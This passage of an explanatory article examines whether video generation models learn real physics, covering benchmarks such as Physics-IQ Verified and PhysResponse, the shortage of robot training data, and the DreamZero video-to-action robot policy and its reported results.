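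Some of the low scores came from flaws in the test. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 videos that models had to continue. They found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 of them, and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. One description, for example, left out how fast a tennis ball rolls towards a duck. Clearer descriptions raised most models' scores, but removing the unrelated movement lowered every model's score.

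The corrections also changed the ranking of six newer models. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. Rädsch and colleagues found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a score for a closed model can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that video models can solve visual tasks they were not trained to do. *Apple-π* (2026) examines how far this kind of reasoning extends to physics and reports two limits. Models generally do worse when several laws apply in turn, as when a glass slides, tips and falls, because the position and speed at the end of one stage have to carry over into the next. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, even though the laws are the same.

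### Changing the gravity

A generated video can look realistic and still follow the wrong physics. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested ten models on simulated scenes with different gravity, friction or starting speeds. Each model received a picture and a text stating these values, then generated a video of what happened next. To find out which gravity a video followed, the team simulated the same scene with many gravity values and chose the value that best matched the video's motion.

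This works only if the other conditions stay fixed. An object sliding across a level surface slows down at a rate of

μ × g

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. Halving the friction and doubling the gravity would give exactly the same motion.

| Condition | Lowest error among the ten models | Error for physically correct videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 73.5% (MiniMax-H3) | 3.6% |
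| Friction | 68.7% (MiniMax-H3) | 1.4% |
| Starting speed | 53.5% (Cosmos3-Nano) | 1.1% |

The gravity in the videos was almost unrelated to the gravity in the text. In one case, the text specified the Moon's gravity, 1.6 metres per second squared, but MiniMax-H3 generated motion that fitted 11.8.

That is fairly close to the Earth's 9.8 m/s². A model that had learned the Earth's gravity perfectly but ignored the value given in the text would also do badly on this test, yet it might work well for a robot on Earth. The errors in friction and speed matter more, because both vary in any kitchen. But these errors may also come partly from trouble with numbers in text rather than with physics.

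The team also looked for points where a small change reverses the outcome. In one scene, a fast-moving book tips a can onto a shelf, while a slower one leaves it on the table. To pass, a model has to get both outcomes right. When the text partly described the outcome, the best model, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, passed 42% of the cases the team could judge. Without that description, no model passed more than 12%.

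Scoring the outcomes in pairs reveals models that ignore the condition. A model that always predicts that the can stays on the table is right half the time but never gets both outcomes in a pair right. PhysRVG showed this pattern, scoring 50% on single outcomes near the tipping point and 0% on pairs. A robot could not use such a model to choose between a gentle push and a firm one.

Common measures of video quality miss these failures. A frozen copy of the first frame scored better than all ten models on three measures of similarity to the correct video. Most of a scene stays still, and an object that doesn't move can end up closer to its correct position than one that moves the wrong way.

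Li and colleagues reduced the errors by training one model further on simulated videos labelled with their physical values. They then tested it on kinds of interaction that were not in those videos. Depending on the version, its gravity error fell from 140% to 40–69% and its speed error from 93% to 13–16%. But more accurate physics didn't always lead to the right outcome. With the most detailed descriptions, one of the two main versions passed fewer pairs than the original model.

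### How much robot data there is

Besides predicting a scene, a robot has to learn which motor commands produce a movement, and recordings that include those commands are scarce. In the personal essay *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics*, Nvidia researcher Jang (2026) argues that the main obstacle to capable robots is data, rather than hardware, algorithms or computing power. Laboratories celebrate collecting thousands of hours of remote operation, in which a person steers a robot through a task.

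A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 200,000 years to read the text that trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while 5,000 hours of robot recordings would play in seven months. An hour of reading is hard to compare with an hour of movement, but the gap is still very large in tokens. At 30 tokens per second of video, the figure used earlier to compare video with text, the recordings come to about 540 million tokens, against DeepSeek's 33 trillion.

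Jang proposes to fill the gap with 100 million hours of video from cameras that people wear on their heads or wrists. He equates this to about 150 lifetimes, or about 225 counting only waking hours.

He thinks remote operation can't reach this scale because each hour of data needs a robot and an operator, but this is less of an obstacle than he suggests. Ten thousand robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would record 100 million hours in five years. At $20 an hour, and not counting the cost of the robots, the operators' wages would come to $2 billion, about as much as AMI Labs and World Labs together raised in early 2026.

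Jang's objection about variety is stronger. Researchers choose the tasks and places for remote operation, so the recordings leave out most of the unusual situations that occur in everyday life. Ten thousand robots repeating the same few tasks would produce a lot of data but cover few of these situations.

### Turning a video model into a robot controller

DreamZero, a system that Jang helped to lead, starts from a video model with 14 billion parameters trained on web video. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe how they trained it further on about 500 hours of remote operation. The recordings show a two-armed robot at work in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. DreamZero learned to generate the next frames together with the motor commands that go with them:

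p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | video, past)

Here "past" also includes the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The first factor describes how the scene should look as the robot carries out the instruction, and the second describes which commands would make it look that way. The model can learn much of the first from web video, so it needs robot recordings mainly for the second.

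An action-conditioned world model such as V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the result of each of many possible actions. DreamZero instead predicts video of one course of events and works out the commands that would produce it, so it doesn't compare alternatives before it acts. It can produce new actions about seven times a second. After each short series of actions, it replaces its predicted frames with real camera images, which keeps errors in the video from building up.

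Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two leading robot models, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, which start from models of still images and text and go straight from camera images to actions. They trained one version of each from scratch on the same 500 hours of data. The other versions had already learned from thousands of hours of robot data before that training. Each model made 80 attempts per row of the table, in new surroundings with new objects. The scores are average task progress, which gives credit for partly finished tasks.

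| Tasks | GR00T and π0.5, no earlier robot data | Better of the two, with earlier robot data | DreamZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training recordings | Near 0% | 27.4% | 62.2% |
| Not in the training recordings | Under 1% | 16.3% | 39.5% |

Remote operation clearly helps, since thousands of extra hours of it raised the rival models from almost nothing to 27.4%. DreamZero did better without those hours, which suggests that web video can replace a lot of robot data. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though. The team matched training steps and examples per step, but a larger model does more computation in each step. Nvidia also ran the trials itself.

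Measuring task progress makes robots look more capable than a user would find them, because it gives credit for unfinished tasks. In a separate test with a single robot arm and a public set of recordings, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but finished only nine of its 40 attempts (22.5%), compared with five for GR00T and three for π0.5. With so few successes, the differences between the models could be due to chance.

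DreamZero's advantage also shrank when the robots trained on many recordings of the task itself. Each model trained on 12 to 40 hours of recordings for each of three tasks, then attempted each task ten times. DreamZero was much better at packing fruit, but about level with the best rival at folding shirts and clearing tables. Video pretraining therefore seems most useful when robot data is scarce.

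### Twelve minutes of human video

Ye and colleagues also ran a small test of Jang's proposal. They recorded 12 minutes of first-person video of people doing nine tasks that DreamZero had not learned. They trained DreamZero to predict these videos, without giving it the movements as commands. Its average progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Twenty minutes of video of a different robot raised it to 55.4%.

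The 16-point gain from human video is uncertain. The two averages have standard errors of 7.6 and 10.4 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 13 points. The videos also showed the same tasks the robot then attempted. The result suggests that a robot can learn from watching a demonstration, but it doesn't show that general footage of human life would help with tasks nobody demonstrated.

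Simulation could supply more examples and can vary conditions that are hard to change in reality. Li and colleagues used simulated videos to make a video model more accurate on real footage of falling and sliding objects. They did not test whether a robot using the improved model would act better.

### When the video shows success

Developers would need fewer real trials if they could trust a learned simulator. Ye and colleagues report that their robot's movements closely matched the generated video, even when the video showed a poor way to do the task. Most failures came from the video rather than from converting it into motor commands.

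This agreement concerns the robot's movement, but to replace real trials, a simulator also has to predict correctly what the movement achieves. If a cup lands safely on the shelf in the video, the real cup should too. A simulator that overestimates success can still be useful if it ranks controllers correctly, for example by predicting success rates of 90% and 70% for two controllers that really achieve 60% and 40%. But a simulator that shows the same outcome for a fast push and a slow one would rate two controllers equally even if only one of them pushes fast enough.

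Of 2,385 cases in which Li and colleagues could check both the gravity and the outcome, 929 had the right outcome despite a large error in gravity. This is evidence against Jang's argument that a model must have learned the underlying dynamics if it accurately predicts a hand grasping a cup. A simulator that predicts the right outcome with the wrong physics may match real trials in familiar conditions and then fail with a heavier cup or a wetter table.

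The danger is greater for an agent that practises inside the simulator, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent did. DreamZero is less exposed because it doesn't search for high-scoring plans.

### What more video would teach

These results could mean that physical skill will grow with data, as language skill did. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that the variety of physical experience in the training data sets the limit on how well a system can generalise, and that better network designs and more computing power only help it reach that limit sooner. It proposes training first on web video, then on filtered and partly synthetic data, and finally on a small set of real robot recordings.

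Some of the evidence fits this reading well. Kang's models improved sharply on new combinations as their training data grew and became more varied. Ye and colleagues found that DreamZero learned more from varied recordings than from the same number of hours of repeated tasks, and that a larger video model led to better actions. If most of DreamZero's failures begin in the predicted video, better video prediction should help the robot succeed more often.

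If this reading is right, robots will get steadily better at unfamiliar tasks as developers add human video, even if the amount of robot data stays the same. Errors in friction and speed should also shrink without special training on labelled simulations.

The other reading is that video leaves out things a robot needs to know, such as force. To push a mug across a table with acceleration a, a hand needs a force of

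F = m × (a + μg)

where m is the mug's mass. The video shows the acceleration, but neither the mass nor the friction. A full mug and an empty one can slide in exactly the same way, although the hand on the full one pushes twice as hard. More videos of mugs might teach a model how heavy mugs usually are, but not how heavy this one is. A robot with a force sensor could find out with one gentle push.

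Kang and colleagues found a visual version of this problem. In some of their simulations, whether a ball fitted through a gap depended on a difference of about one pixel, and the model generated a plausible but wrong result. Videos of people also show tasks done with human hands, and a robot with a simple gripper may need a different method. In Jang's example, a person picks up a credit card by sliding a fingertip under its edge, while a simple gripper has to push the card to the edge of the table first, which a robot wouldn't learn from watching people.

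Rare failures are hard to learn from video and to measure in trials. Even if a robot succeeded in all 80 attempts of a test like Ye's, its true failure rate could still be almost 4%. That might be acceptable for picking up fruit but not for carrying hot drinks.

If this second reading is right, robots should keep improving at reaching for things and placing them correctly, but level off at tasks that depend on weight or grip. A fairly small amount of touch and force data should then bring large gains.

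Current robots show some of this pattern. Jang writes that DreamZero tends to choose a plausible approach to an unfamiliar task but doesn't carry it out accurately or reliably. However, DreamZero beat its rivals at folding and stacking clothes, which involves a lot of contact, using only cameras and the positions of its joints. Gripping cloth twice as hard as necessary does no harm, so a wet glass would be a harder test.

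The two readings partly agree. Jang accepts that video lacks force, contact and touch, but expects a model trained on enough video to need only a little data about them, just as DreamZero needed only 500 hours of recorded actions. He acknowledges that nobody has shown this yet. Zidan and colleagues also leave open whether watching video can be enough, or whether a model has to act on the world to learn how it works.
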